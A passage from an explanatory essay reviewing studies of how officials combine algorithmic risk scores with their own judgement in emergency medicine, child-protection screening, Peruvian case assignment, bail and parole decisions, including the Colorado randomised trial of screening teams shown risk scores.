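2. Count the mistakes in the expert's actual decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to determine whether to swap the two decisions, then count the mistakes again.
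4. Repeat the third step many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the expert uses only the recorded facts, chance determines which member of a pair gets which decision, so swapping the two decisions should help as often as it hurts. If the real decisions do better than almost all the shuffled ones, the expert is probably using information outside *X*.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who went to one of three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. Hospitals can also base this decision on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a points system with nine inputs. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient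 neither died nor returned to hospital in that time. Doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients and made the correct decision for about 55 per cent. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct for about 60 per cent. It would have admitted 98 per cent of the serious cases, while the doctors admitted 99 per cent.

The doctors nevertheless contributed something beyond the score's inputs. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have created an extra mistake in 42 pairs and removed one in only 2. With 1,808 pairs, of which 265 were not exact matches, the figures were 66 and 4. None of the 1,000 random reshuffles of the decisions did as well as the real ones. This may be partly because doctors can ask patients about blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include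 these drugs, and a patient's medical record may not mention them.

This result shows only that doctors used something beyond nine numbers, and a model with access to the full medical record might capture some of it. The test also doesn't show which patients the extra information helps with. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, address that question by grouping cases that "look the same" to the available models. They prove that if human judgement predicts the outcome within a group, using it there improves on any of those models. They also find that analysts can identify such cases in advance. The argument that a more accurate model should decide alone relied on officials being unable to pick out the cases where they do better, but an analyst may be able to pick them out even if the officials can't.

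The test would be hard to run in a bail court. The informative pairs are people with the same records who received different decisions and had different outcomes. Selective labels hide these pairs, because one of the two people would have been in jail. The hospitals largely avoided this problem because they could see whether a discharged patient returned, and a separate specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. Matching is also hard when a model uses hundreds of items, as Allegheny's does. An agency could pair cases by score instead, but the test would then show only that staff add something to that model.

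### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

After the tool launched at Allegheny's hotline, a software fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the true figures, so screeners often saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the two scores for referrals up to December 2017, excluding those where the screener had no choice.

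The errors mostly understated risk, according to counts in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Of 10,946 referrals after the launch, the displayed score was too low in 5,836, too high in 2,652 and correct in 2,458, though most of the errors were small. The mandatory screen-in flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried it, and appeared by mistake on only 41 others.

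Screeners compensated well for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60 per cent of cases where the correct score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. After these visits, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Investigators don't see the score, so the displayed score can't have influenced them directly.

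The later version also compares referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If screeners had ignored the display completely, the odds should have been the same for both groups. The difference probably arose because the fault didn't affect families at random. An erroneous zero can erase a family's history only if the family has one, so the affected families may have been in more danger than even their correct scores implied. The comparison therefore can't measure how skilled the screeners were, but it does show that they weren't simply following the display.

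There is much less evidence on false alarms. Screeners overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones. They sent an investigator in 57 per cent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases. But the wrongly flagged referrals seem to have been more likely to be investigated than similar referrals without a flag, and less likely to turn out to need an investigation. Because there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, this is weak evidence that the flags made screeners too compliant.

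Screeners had heard the call, and they could also open the same county records that the software had misread. Their response to the fault is therefore good evidence that people can correct faulty inputs, but we can't tell how much they relied on private information. A screener who finds three earlier referrals in a file where the software counted none has simply read *X* correctly. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, and someone who has always worked with a score may be less inclined to open the file.

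### Case assignment at a Peruvian agency

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency, that tested what happens when managers lose their discretion altogether. The agency's algorithm divided cases against companies among legal analysts, which managers had previously done as they saw fit. It was designed to get as many cases as possible finished before they expired and to spread the work evenly, not to predict risk. The agency randomly assigned analysts to receive lists from either the algorithm or their managers. The final sample had 56 analysts in the algorithm's group and 39 in the managers' group, with 1,405 cases between them. To keep the two sets of cases comparable, the agency first had the algorithm allocate every case, then erased the lists for the managers' group and let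 managers redistribute those cases.

Replacing the managers' choices with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases that analysts finished by the end of 2023 by 5 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between cases and between analysts. Analysts in the managers' group finished 44.1 per cent on time. The estimate is uncertain, as it is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and a check based on reshuffling the random assignment gave a p-value of 0.07. Without most of the adjustments, the estimated drop is 4.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5. Fines and appeals were much the same in both groups, so the drop in speed doesn't appear to have come with better work.

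Managers seem to have done better by matching analysts to cases. Under their lists, cases given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to other analysts. Under the algorithm's lists, the difference was 3 points and could easily have been chance. Timely completion also fell more for complex cases, by roughly 9.5 points compared with less than 1 point for simple ones, though this difference too is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

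Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' success to knowledge that is hard to record, such as who writes well and who is reliable under pressure. Managers probably knew things that the algorithm could not have used, since the agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the algorithm. But the agency had records of each case's complexity and most analysts' experience. A better algorithm could have used these records to match experience to complexity, so some of the loss may reflect poor design. Managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which may have improved their choices. And since the experiment compared full discretion with none, it can't show how managers would have done if they had changed only a few of the algorithm's assignments.

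### When models read free text

Much of what officials know beyond a model's score is in call notes, police reports and accounts of home visits. Conventional risk models need numbers and categories, so they leave most of this text unused. Language models can turn it into usable data. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a document that would improve an existing recommendation.

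The system, ComplLLM, is trained in three main stages. A language model lists the findings that appear across a collection of documents and marks which documents contain each one. A regression then estimates how much each combination of findings would improve the best decision available to someone who already has the recommendation. Finally, the researchers train the model to report the smallest useful set of findings, rewarding it according to that improvement. A finding that predicts the outcome but only repeats the recommendation earns no reward. The reward therefore makes one of the tests for extenuating information, whether a fact predicts *Y* given *X*, a training target.

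In one experiment, 232 online participants judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. They were right 60.9 per cent of the time with ComplLLM's findings and 49.8 per cent without them. With a direct prediction from another model, they were right 48.2 per cent of the time, even though that prediction was the most informative aid. People may find it easier to use a specific fact than a second opinion. But rating toxicity is very different from making decisions about bail or child protection. The "recommendation" came from one group of human raters, and the right answer was the majority view of a larger pool.

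When the researchers showed two doctors the system's findings on heart patients, a cardiologist noticed that it had missed one patient's history of cardiac problems. The system also discards findings that are too rare to estimate reliably, so it would miss many broken-leg cases.

If a hotline adopted a model that reads call notes, the information its screeners could add would change. Suppose a caller's statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the old model, which ignores the statement, gives a risk of 30 per cent. The screener should raise it to 56 per cent. A new model that uses the notes properly would already give 56 per cent, so a screener who adjusted for the statement out of habit would count it twice and reach 79 per cent.

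The screener would still have an advantage when a caller's remarks were not typed up, the notes contain mistakes, a fact is very rare, or a danger seldom leads to a child's removal. Guo and colleagues suggest re-estimating periodically which findings add to a recommendation, because both the recommendations and the cases may change. The agency would also have to tell its screeners whenever the model starts using information they are used to adding themselves.

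## Discretion that adds information and discretion that adds noise

Suppose a bail judge reads that a defendant has no telephone and jails him although the model recommends release. If people without telephones miss court more often than others with the same score, the judge has added information. If they don't, the judge has added noise, because who goes to jail now depends partly on something unrelated to risk.

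Because of selective labels, nobody can tell from this one case which it was. Even a lenient override, which has a visible result, proves little by itself. A defendant with a 40 per cent risk will usually behave well, so a judge who releases him will usually feel vindicated, even if the reason for releasing him was bad. To separate useful overrides from harmful ones, researchers need many cases and a way to account for the outcomes they can't see.

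### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge and a model assess the same 1,000 defendants. Each would release 800, but they disagree about 200 of the 1,000. "Misconduct" here means a missed hearing or an arrest for a new crime.

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Model would release | 700 defendants, 84 with misconduct | 100 defendants, outcomes unknown |
| Model would detain | 100 defendants, 36 with misconduct | 100 defendants, outcomes unknown |

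The judge's misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15 per cent. The model's rate depends on everyone in the top row, including the 100 people the judge jailed. It is 10.5 per cent if none of those 100 would have committed misconduct, 23 per cent if all of them would have, and equal to the judge's if 36 would have.

The judge may have jailed these 100 because of threats that no database contains. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations which ignore such private information are misleading. If we assume that the 100 would have behaved like the 700 beside them, of whom 12 per cent committed misconduct, the model's rate comes to 12 per cent and it easily beats the judge. But that assumes the judge knew nothing useful, which is what the comparison was meant to test.

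Outcomes can be missing for reasons other than the judge's view of risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the missing outcomes include those of defendants who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail.

For some kinds of case there may be no outcomes to observe, because every judge refuses release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using this agreement to fill in the missing outcomes, on the basis that the judges all expect the same one. This is sensible if the judges are right, but it would also hide any mistake they share. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) is more cautious, deriving only a range of possible results when the judge may have information the model lacks. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people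 with the same recorded facts, a judge's decision to release is unrelated to how those people would behave.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

The method described earlier avoids part of the problem. It uses a model to choose which of the defendants released by lenient judges to jail, until the detention rate matches that of stricter judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) used this method to compare judges with a model.

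In a hypothetical example, lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released commit misconduct. Strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000, and 130 commit misconduct, so jailing 100 more people prevents 20 cases. If a model instead chose which 100 of the lenient judges' 900 to jail, and its picks included 45 of the 150 who committed misconduct, 105 cases would remain. That is 25 fewer than under the strict judges, at the same release rate.

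Researchers can't run this calculation in reverse by letting the model release people whom even the lenient judges jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method, known as contraction, a heuristic and develops a more formal approach.

Chilton's *Judges as Referees* quotes the main estimates for New York City, which come from cases between 2008 and 2013. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results in national data.

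Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict what judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. This "predicted judge" captures a judge's usual response to the recorded facts and leaves out everything else, whether useful private information or a bad mood. If the private information helped more than the moods hurt, real judges should have done better than the model's predictions of their decisions, but they did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

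Like the older studies of clinical prediction, this one compares a model with people who had not seen its predictions.

### Judges who can see the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who see a model's recommendation and can override it. The detailed figures below come from their 2023 working paper.

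The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as a defendant's age, criminal record and current charges. It recommends detention for the highest band of scores, about 16 per cent of cases, and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

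Judges in this city generally decide from a written report before the hearing. The report contains the score and the facts behind it, plus facts the tool doesn't use, such as homelessness, a missing telephone number, details of the charge and an officer's warning that the defendant may be dangerous. The hearing is by video link and usually lasts less than five minutes. So the judges' private information in this study comes mostly from the report, and very little comes from meeting the defendant.

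Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure how well judges rank defendants by risk, separately from how many they release. They estimate that releasing the 69 per cent of defendants the model ranks as safest would lead to a misconduct rate of 11.5 per cent, and releasing everybody would lead to a rate of 14.7 per cent. A judge who agreed with the model's ranking but released more people would therefore have a higher misconduct rate without being any worse at prediction. At the same release rate, a judge who follows the ranking will match the model exactly, so any gap must come from releasing different people.

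The comparison takes four steps:

1. Find the score at which the model would release the same share of defendants as the judge. For a judge who releases 84.5 per cent, that means everyone with 18 points or fewer.
2. Estimate how much misconduct there would be if everyone up to that score went free. To do this, the researchers plot each judge's release rate for these defendants against the misconduct rate among those released. They draw a straight line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent.
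3. Repeat this for nine cut-offs, with release rates from 69 to 100 per cent, and join up the results.
4. Calculate how many judges have more misconduct than the model, allowing for chance.

The second step relies on how the court assigns judges. Defendants get whoever is on duty, so judges working comparable shifts see comparable people. A judge who released all of them would reveal their average risk directly. The line estimates that average.

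Correcting for chance raises the share of judges who do worse than the model from 76 to 90 per cent. A judge with few cases can look better than the model through luck. Because most judges' true results seem to be worse than the model's, luck makes more judges wrongly appear better than the model than wrongly appear worse.

### How the judges did

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15 per cent) higher than it would have been if the model had chosen whom to release at the judges' own release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the model and 10 per cent did better, and they repeat these figures in the published abstract. They still describe most judges' overrides as no better than random, since about 69 per cent of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants.

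Judges also differed widely. After adjusting for shifts, a judge near the top of the range had a misconduct rate 6.6 points higher than one near the bottom. This difference doesn't seem to be mainly luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that a judge whose predicted gap with the model was one point wider in the first half had, on average, a gap 0.69 points wider in the second.

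The evidence that some judges beat the model is weaker than the evidence that most don't. The estimated 90 per cent of judges who don't beat the model has a standard error of 6 points, so the true figure could be close to 100. A more sophisticated model built from the same recorded facts would have outperformed 95 per cent of the judges. The estimates for most individual judges are also too imprecise for a court to use in deciding who should keep discretion.

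### Testing the extrapolation

There was almost no relationship between a judge's release rate and the rate of misconduct among the people that judge released. If judges had been good at spotting dangerous people whom the model missed, those who jailed more people should have had less misconduct among those they released. The lack of a relationship is the simplest reason to believe that the extra detentions achieved little, and it doesn't depend on extrapolation.

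The comparison with the model also holds up fairly well under a different method. At the lower cut-offs, at least one judge usually released everybody, so the researchers hardly needed to extrapolate. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best and worst for the remaining defendants, 87 to 90 per cent of judges still did worse than the model. Without random assignment, the same kind of best- and worst-case assumptions would allow any figure from 0 to 98 per cent.

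The comparison with a lottery depends much more on the method of analysis. Giving more weight to the most lenient judges raises the share of judges who do worse than chance from 69 to 92 per cent, while leaving out the adjustment for shifts lowers it to 41 per cent.

The line's estimate that 14.7 per cent of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released may also be too low. Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of these committed misconduct, so the estimate implies that only about 9 per cent of the people in jail would have done so. Yet the jailed defendants had, on average, about twice as many earlier arrests as those released. Judges may really have jailed unusually safe people with long records, but a line that was slightly too low would produce the same result. If the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation,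 the overall rate would be about 16.7 per cent. That is two standard errors above the estimate, and it would mean that judges on average did better than a lottery.

The average judge, by contrast, matched the model only if about 27 per cent of the people jailed against a recommendation to release would otherwise have committed misconduct. The rate was 14 per cent among those whom judges released on the same recommendation. A gap that large is possible, but it's hard to reconcile with the finding that stricter judges had no less misconduct in their cases.

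### Other things judges might want

A judge who looks unskilled may be pursuing a goal that the misconduct rate doesn't measure. The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they could still care more about violence than about missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and found that 91 per cent of judges did worse than the model. When they counted only missed hearings, 76 per cent did worse.

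Racial fairness doesn't explain the results either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap in release rates than the model when white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct were compared. More accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. At least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the model within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

These checks can't detect aims that depend on facts nobody recorded, such as concern for a defendant's children. Judges may also consider the next election, or respond to how a recommendation changes the downside of a decision, as Albright suggests in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

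Money bail makes the overrides harder to interpret. The study counts a defendant as released if he got out at any time before trial, whatever the judge intended. Of the defendants released against the model's recommendation, 82 per cent had paid money bail. Some of those judges may have set a sum they thought the defendant couldn't afford, so some apparent errors in predicting misconduct may have been errors in judging what the defendant could pay. The result for the public is the same, but a court trying to improve its judges' decisions would need to know which mistake they were making.

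### What the more skilled judges do differently

To study why the judges differed, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They put a judge in the low-skill group if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that the judge did worse than the model. The other 19 judges formed the high-skill group. That is about three times as many as the estimated 10 per cent of judges who beat the model, so the high-skill group probably includes some who don't.

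The researchers then used the predicted-judge method to separate two parts of each group's performance:

| Misconduct compared with the model | High-skill judges (19) | Low-skill judges (43) |
|---|---|---|
| Total difference | 1.5 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
| Part predictable from the recorded facts | 0.2 points higher | 0.7 points higher |
| Remainder | 1.7 points lower | 2.8 points higher |

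High-skill and low-skill judges respond to the recorded facts in much the same way, and slightly less well than the model. They differ almost entirely in the part of their decisions that those facts don't explain, which Angelova and colleagues attribute mainly to private information. Departing from their usual response to the facts improves high-skill judges' decisions and worsens those of low-skill judges.

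This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers sorted the judges by their results and then looked for explanations in the same cases, so the unexplained part of a judge's advantage would include any good luck. When they coded extra facts from the written reports, such as homelessness and the officer's warnings, and added them to the prediction, the high-skill judges' unexplained advantage fell only from 1.74 to 1.67 points. If judges do decide from the report, either the useful information is in details the researchers didn't code, or skilled judges combine the facts in ways the prediction missed.

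Low-skill and high-skill judges use the reports differently. Among defendants with the same score and recorded facts, low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, while high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. Angelova and colleagues say an out-of-state address is not a strong predictor of misconduct. A violent charge involving an adult does predict misconduct, but it reduced the chance of release by only 2 points among low-skill judges, compared with 4 among high-skill judges.

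The clearest example of noise is how judges react to a shocking case. After judges first dealt with a defendant arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rates fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts before recovering. Usually a different judge had released that defendant, and the case gave almost no information about the next one. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among the people judges still released did not detectably drop, although the estimate is imprecise.

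Low-skill judges accounted for the reaction. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.064).

High-skill judges did not override the model less often than other judges. The researchers also found no clear relationship between skill and years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree or work as a prosecutor. But they studied only 62 judges, so they could have missed quite large differences. The margin of error for experience is more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. This was the only significant result among the career and personal characteristics tested, and it became less certain when the researchers analyzed all the characteristics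 together. But former officers still did clearly worse on a finer measure of performance.

### What the judges said they considered

In 2021 and early 2022, the researchers asked the judges to rate the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail. Of the 62 judges, 28 answered the relevant questions, 11 of them from the high-skill group. The two groups gave similar weight to the facts that the model uses, but differed on some of the others. The table shows the share of each group who rated a factor above the median:

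| Factor | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 64% | 24% |
| Substance abuse | 91% | 59% |
| Financial resources | 73% | 35% |
| Race | 0% | 12% |

The first three differences fit how the groups set conditions of release. At the same risk score, low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail, which requires them to guess what a defendant can pay. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision.

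The finding about race is much weaker than the percentages make it look, because 12 per cent of 17 judges is two people. The survey also asked about money bail rather than overrides, and judges may not know or admit what influences them.

If release conditions such as treatment or supervision make people less likely to reoffend, the defendants released by high-skill judges may commit less misconduct partly because these judges change what defendants do, not only because they predict it better. That would still be a good use of discretion, but telling other judges to pay attention to addiction would then do little unless they also ordered treatment.

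It's also hard to know how far results from one city apply elsewhere. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers on both sides would have more private information and more opportunities to be misled by it. The situation is also different for a hotline screener who has spoken to the caller.

### Overrides that change the outcome

Parole supervision in Georgia shows that it is harder to tell whether discretion adds information or noise when an override changes a person's later behaviour. Each person on parole gets a risk score from 1 to 10. The recommended supervision is standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8 and specialised for 9 and 10, but officers can choose a stricter or more lenient level. In the unpublished paper *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were close to a threshold. Powell works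 for the state agency that supervises people on parole.

Within three years, police had rearrested 55 per cent of the parolees whom officers moved to stricter supervision, compared with 62 per cent of those whose officers followed the recommendation and 63 per cent of those moved to more lenient supervision. The groups already differed in other ways; for example, parolees moved to stricter supervision were older and had fewer drug arrests. Assamidanov and Powell therefore used the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the effect of the overrides. They concluded that stricter supervision reduced rearrests, while more lenient supervision had no significant effect.

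Unlike jailed defendants, all these parolees had a chance to reoffend, but nobody can observe how each of them would have behaved under a different level of supervision. If closer supervision helps everyone, officers would have reduced rearrests even if they had chosen people at random. To show that the officers had useful information, a study would need to find that stricter supervision helped the people they picked more than it would have helped others with the same score.

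## Directing attention to what the model leaves out

A risk score can improve decisions even if officials don't follow it more closely. A child-protection team with ten minutes for each report may spend several minutes piecing together a family's history from old files. If a model has already summarised that history, the team can give more thought to what the model leaves out, such as what a teacher saw that morning. In the earlier examples of complementarity, officials used private information to correct the score, but here the score helps them notice more of that information or make better sense of it.

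The main evidence comes from a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered decisions about 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams could see a risk score for some families but not others. The figures below come from the January 2025 version of the working paper.

### The tool, the meetings and the trial

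Like Allegheny's, the tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5 per cent, 15 means 14 per cent and 20 means 48 per cent. The model uses several hundred items of data, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. It does not use the allegation in the new report. Staff could already look up nearly all the data it uses, so the score summarised that data but added hardly any new facts.

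Three or four teams met each weekday morning to go through the latest reports. Each team had about six members, drawn from a pool of around 170 workers. Typically one member looked up records while another typed notes into a shared document. After someone read the full report aloud, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the score. The team then talked until everyone agreed on whether to send an investigator. Teams sent one for about 30 per cent of reports.

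Staff had training beforehand on why the score should not settle a case. As in Allegheny, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history will probably have a high score, but the team should close the report if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

The trial assigned households at random, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Teams followed the same routine for control households, but the screen showed no score. When a score was available, teams wrote it in their notes in 73 per cent of cases, and they may have read it in others. Managers encouraged staff to check the score but didn't require it, so the trial measures the effect of having access to the score.

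### Why a summary might help

Grimon and Mills start from a worker who can't see a child's true risk, *r*, but only a noisy indication of it, *m*. The noise might come from misreading a file or misunderstanding the caller. A sensible worker doesn't take a noisy indication at face value. They move it towards the average for such children:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × *m*

Here γ is the share of the variation in *m* that reflects real differences in risk. If *m* were all noise, γ would be 0 and the worker would rely on the average alone. If it had no noise, γ would be 1 and the worker would ignore the average.

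Suppose average risk is 10, and true risk varies around it with a variance of 4. If the noise also has a variance of 4, γ is 0.5, so a worker who sees signs that suggest a risk of 14 will estimate 12. If the score helps cut the noise variance to 1, γ rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 13.2. For a child whose true risk is 14, the underestimate shrinks from 2 to 0.8. In the model, harm grows with the square of the underestimate, so it falls from 4 units to 0.64.

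This implies that groups whose members differ widely in risk should benefit most, because the group average is a poor guide to any one member's risk. Less noise should also reduce the harm from overestimating a group's average risk, because workers would rely less on that estimate.

The model assumes that the score reduces noise, which is the point in question. It also leaves out double counting: staff who had read a family's file and then saw a score built from it could easily have counted the same information twice. The trial is therefore a useful test of whether such a score does more good than harm.

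### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills matched the children to statewide hospital records and counted their visits starting 30 days after the first report. They combined five kinds of visits that can indicate abuse or neglect into a harm index, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome per child | Without the score | Change with the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for injuries | 0.210 | −0.060 | 0.024 |
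| High-priority visits | 0.660 | −0.10 | 0.056 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.168 | −0.020 | 0.022 |
| Visits for intentional injuries | 0.020 | −0.0072 | 0.0047 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis | 0.013 | −0.0014 | 0.0043 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

Injury visits fell by 29 per cent, though allowing for sampling error, the true fall could be between about 6 and 51 per cent. Visits with an explicit diagnosis of maltreatment are the most direct measure of what the agency is trying to prevent, but they were too rare for the trial to detect a change.

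Much of the benefit came from a difference in a small number of very bad outcomes. The paper's percentages imply that about 25 of the roughly 34 children with the highest harm index were in the control group, and only 9 or 10 were in the group with scores. Some of these children were more than 20 standard deviations above the mean, so this difference could account for the whole average effect. When Grimon and Mills counted whether a child had each kind of visit, rather than how many, the fall in the index was no longer statistically significant.

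Families who feared another report might also have stayed away from hospitals. Total hospital visits barely changed, which counts against this explanation, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of a quarter.

### Which families the teams chose

Teams seem to have achieved these results by choosing different families to investigate at each level of risk. Their overall rate of investigation was about the same with and without the score, and they investigated no more of the high-scoring children when they had it.

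The main test compares later harm among children whose first report the team closed, with and without the score. Random assignment made families whose teams had the score similar to those whose teams did not, so if closed cases turned out better with the score, teams had probably got better at recognising which children were safe to leave. Later harm among these children was 0.074 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, although this is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

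The clearest example is children with a score of 20. In the control group, those whose reports the teams closed went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams saw the score, the figure was 0.44 lower (p = 0.071), even though they closed just as large a share of these reports. All of these children had the same score, so teams can't have used it to choose which of them to visit.

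Investigators, who did not normally see the score, also found more injuries in the treatment group. They recorded an injury for about 11 per cent of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. The difference is significant at the 5 per cent level and doesn't depend on hospital data.

Better selection can explain the fall in harm only if investigations work very well. By rough arithmetic from the paper's figures, about five sixths of the fall occurred among children whose first report the team had closed. If teams were closing safer cases, they must have been investigating riskier ones, yet the investigated children did no worse afterwards than those in the control group. For better selection to be the explanation, investigations must have prevented nearly all the extra harm those children faced. The trial didn't randomise investigations, so it can't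 test this directly. Chance could also explain the lower harm among closed cases in the group with scores, if a few badly harmed children happened to be in the control group. The injuries that investigators found are the best reason to think that chance doesn't fully explain the fall.

### What the teams wrote down

To find out how teams chose better, Grimon and Mills searched the meeting notes for words about siblings and custody, and for words about time, such as "new", "current" and "prior". Sibling and custody words appeared in 59 per cent of notes when teams did not have the score, and 4 percentage points more when they did (p = 0.059). Time words appeared in 65 per cent of notes without the score and about 4 points more with it (p = 0.039). The increase in time words came mainly from notes about children with medium or high scores, who usually had some history. Grimon and Mills conclude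 that teams paid more attention to the new allegation in light of that history.

The word counts suggest only that teams may have redirected their attention, because nobody measured how much time they spent on each kind of information. The list of time words includes "past", "previous" and "history" as well as "new" and "now", so a team that spent longer on old files would also have used more of them. Grimon and Mills had not expected to have the notes when they registered the trial, and they drew up the word lists after finding no pattern with two more open-ended methods. There was also no clear change in how long teams spent on each report, and they still had to look up family history.

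The pattern of benefits fits the theory somewhat better. The score reduced the harm index by about 0.13 standard deviations in the half of cases where the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and did not reduce it in the other half. The benefit was also larger when discussions lasted at least 15 minutes and when a child had recently been to hospital. A summary should help most when there is a lot to think about, but these children also had more harm to prevent.

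Checking a score may also explain part of the result, since a team that sees any number might remember to consider the whole household. Grimon and Mills think the content of the score mattered but say they can't rule out this explanation.

### Would the model have done better alone?

To show complementarity, the teams with the score must also beat the model. The trial had no group in which the model decided, because state law sometimes requires an investigation of a low-scoring child and sometimes forbids one of a high-scoring child. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what the model would have achieved:

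1. Rank the control group by score and suppose that the model investigates the top 30 per cent.
2. Where the model and the team agree, use the child's actual outcome.
3. Where only the team investigated, assume that the child would have done equally well without a visit.
4. Where only the model would have investigated, subtract an assumed benefit from the child's later harm, and repeat this for a range of benefits.

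The third step deliberately favours the model. Harm was still lower when teams had the score than under the model alone, if a visit reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. Grimon and Mills consider this realistic because children in foster care differ from other children by less than half a standard deviation. But the gap between the teams and the model is not statistically significant, and it roughly disappears if visits have larger benefits.

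This comparison isn't a sharp test of who predicts better, because even an imaginary rule with perfect foresight can do worse than the teams in the same calculation. A rule that selects for investigation the 30 per cent of children who later suffered the most harm does better than the teams only if a visit reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation. The trial therefore gives randomised evidence that teams do better with the score than without it, but only suggestive evidence that they do better than the model.

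A more practical option would be to require a visit for every child who scores 20, a milder version of Allegheny's high-risk default. This rule might have helped a lot when teams had no score, given how badly some of those children fared. Once teams could see the score, it would have helped much less, and it would have increased investigations by a fifth.

### How firm the trial's findings are

Grimon and Mills limited the hospital analysis to the 3,431 children reported in the first year, a restriction that was not in the plan they registered before the trial. They added it later because the other children had only a few months of hospital records and teams could see everyone's score once the trial ended. Those reasons are sensible, and the harm index still falls when all 4,681 children are included. However, it falls by 0.049 instead of 0.061, and the smaller drop is significant only at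 the 10 per cent level.

The two groups in the hospital analysis also differed slightly, because children with an earlier hospital visit were less likely to be in the group with scores. Adjusting for this and other differences gives a fall of 0.056, still significant at the 5 per cent level. About a third of the children randomised are missing from the analysis, some because a sibling was already in the trial and others because of errors in how the software assigned families.

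The findings on race are more fragile. The main regression suggests that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the score, the gap almost vanished. The signal model predicts this if workers had overestimated the average risk of Black children. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The registered plan was to use the score itself instead of splitting it at the median, and the reduction in the gap is not statistically significant when the analysis is done that way. It is also not significant when race is taken from hospital records as well as the agency's own.

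### What teams said in Douglas County

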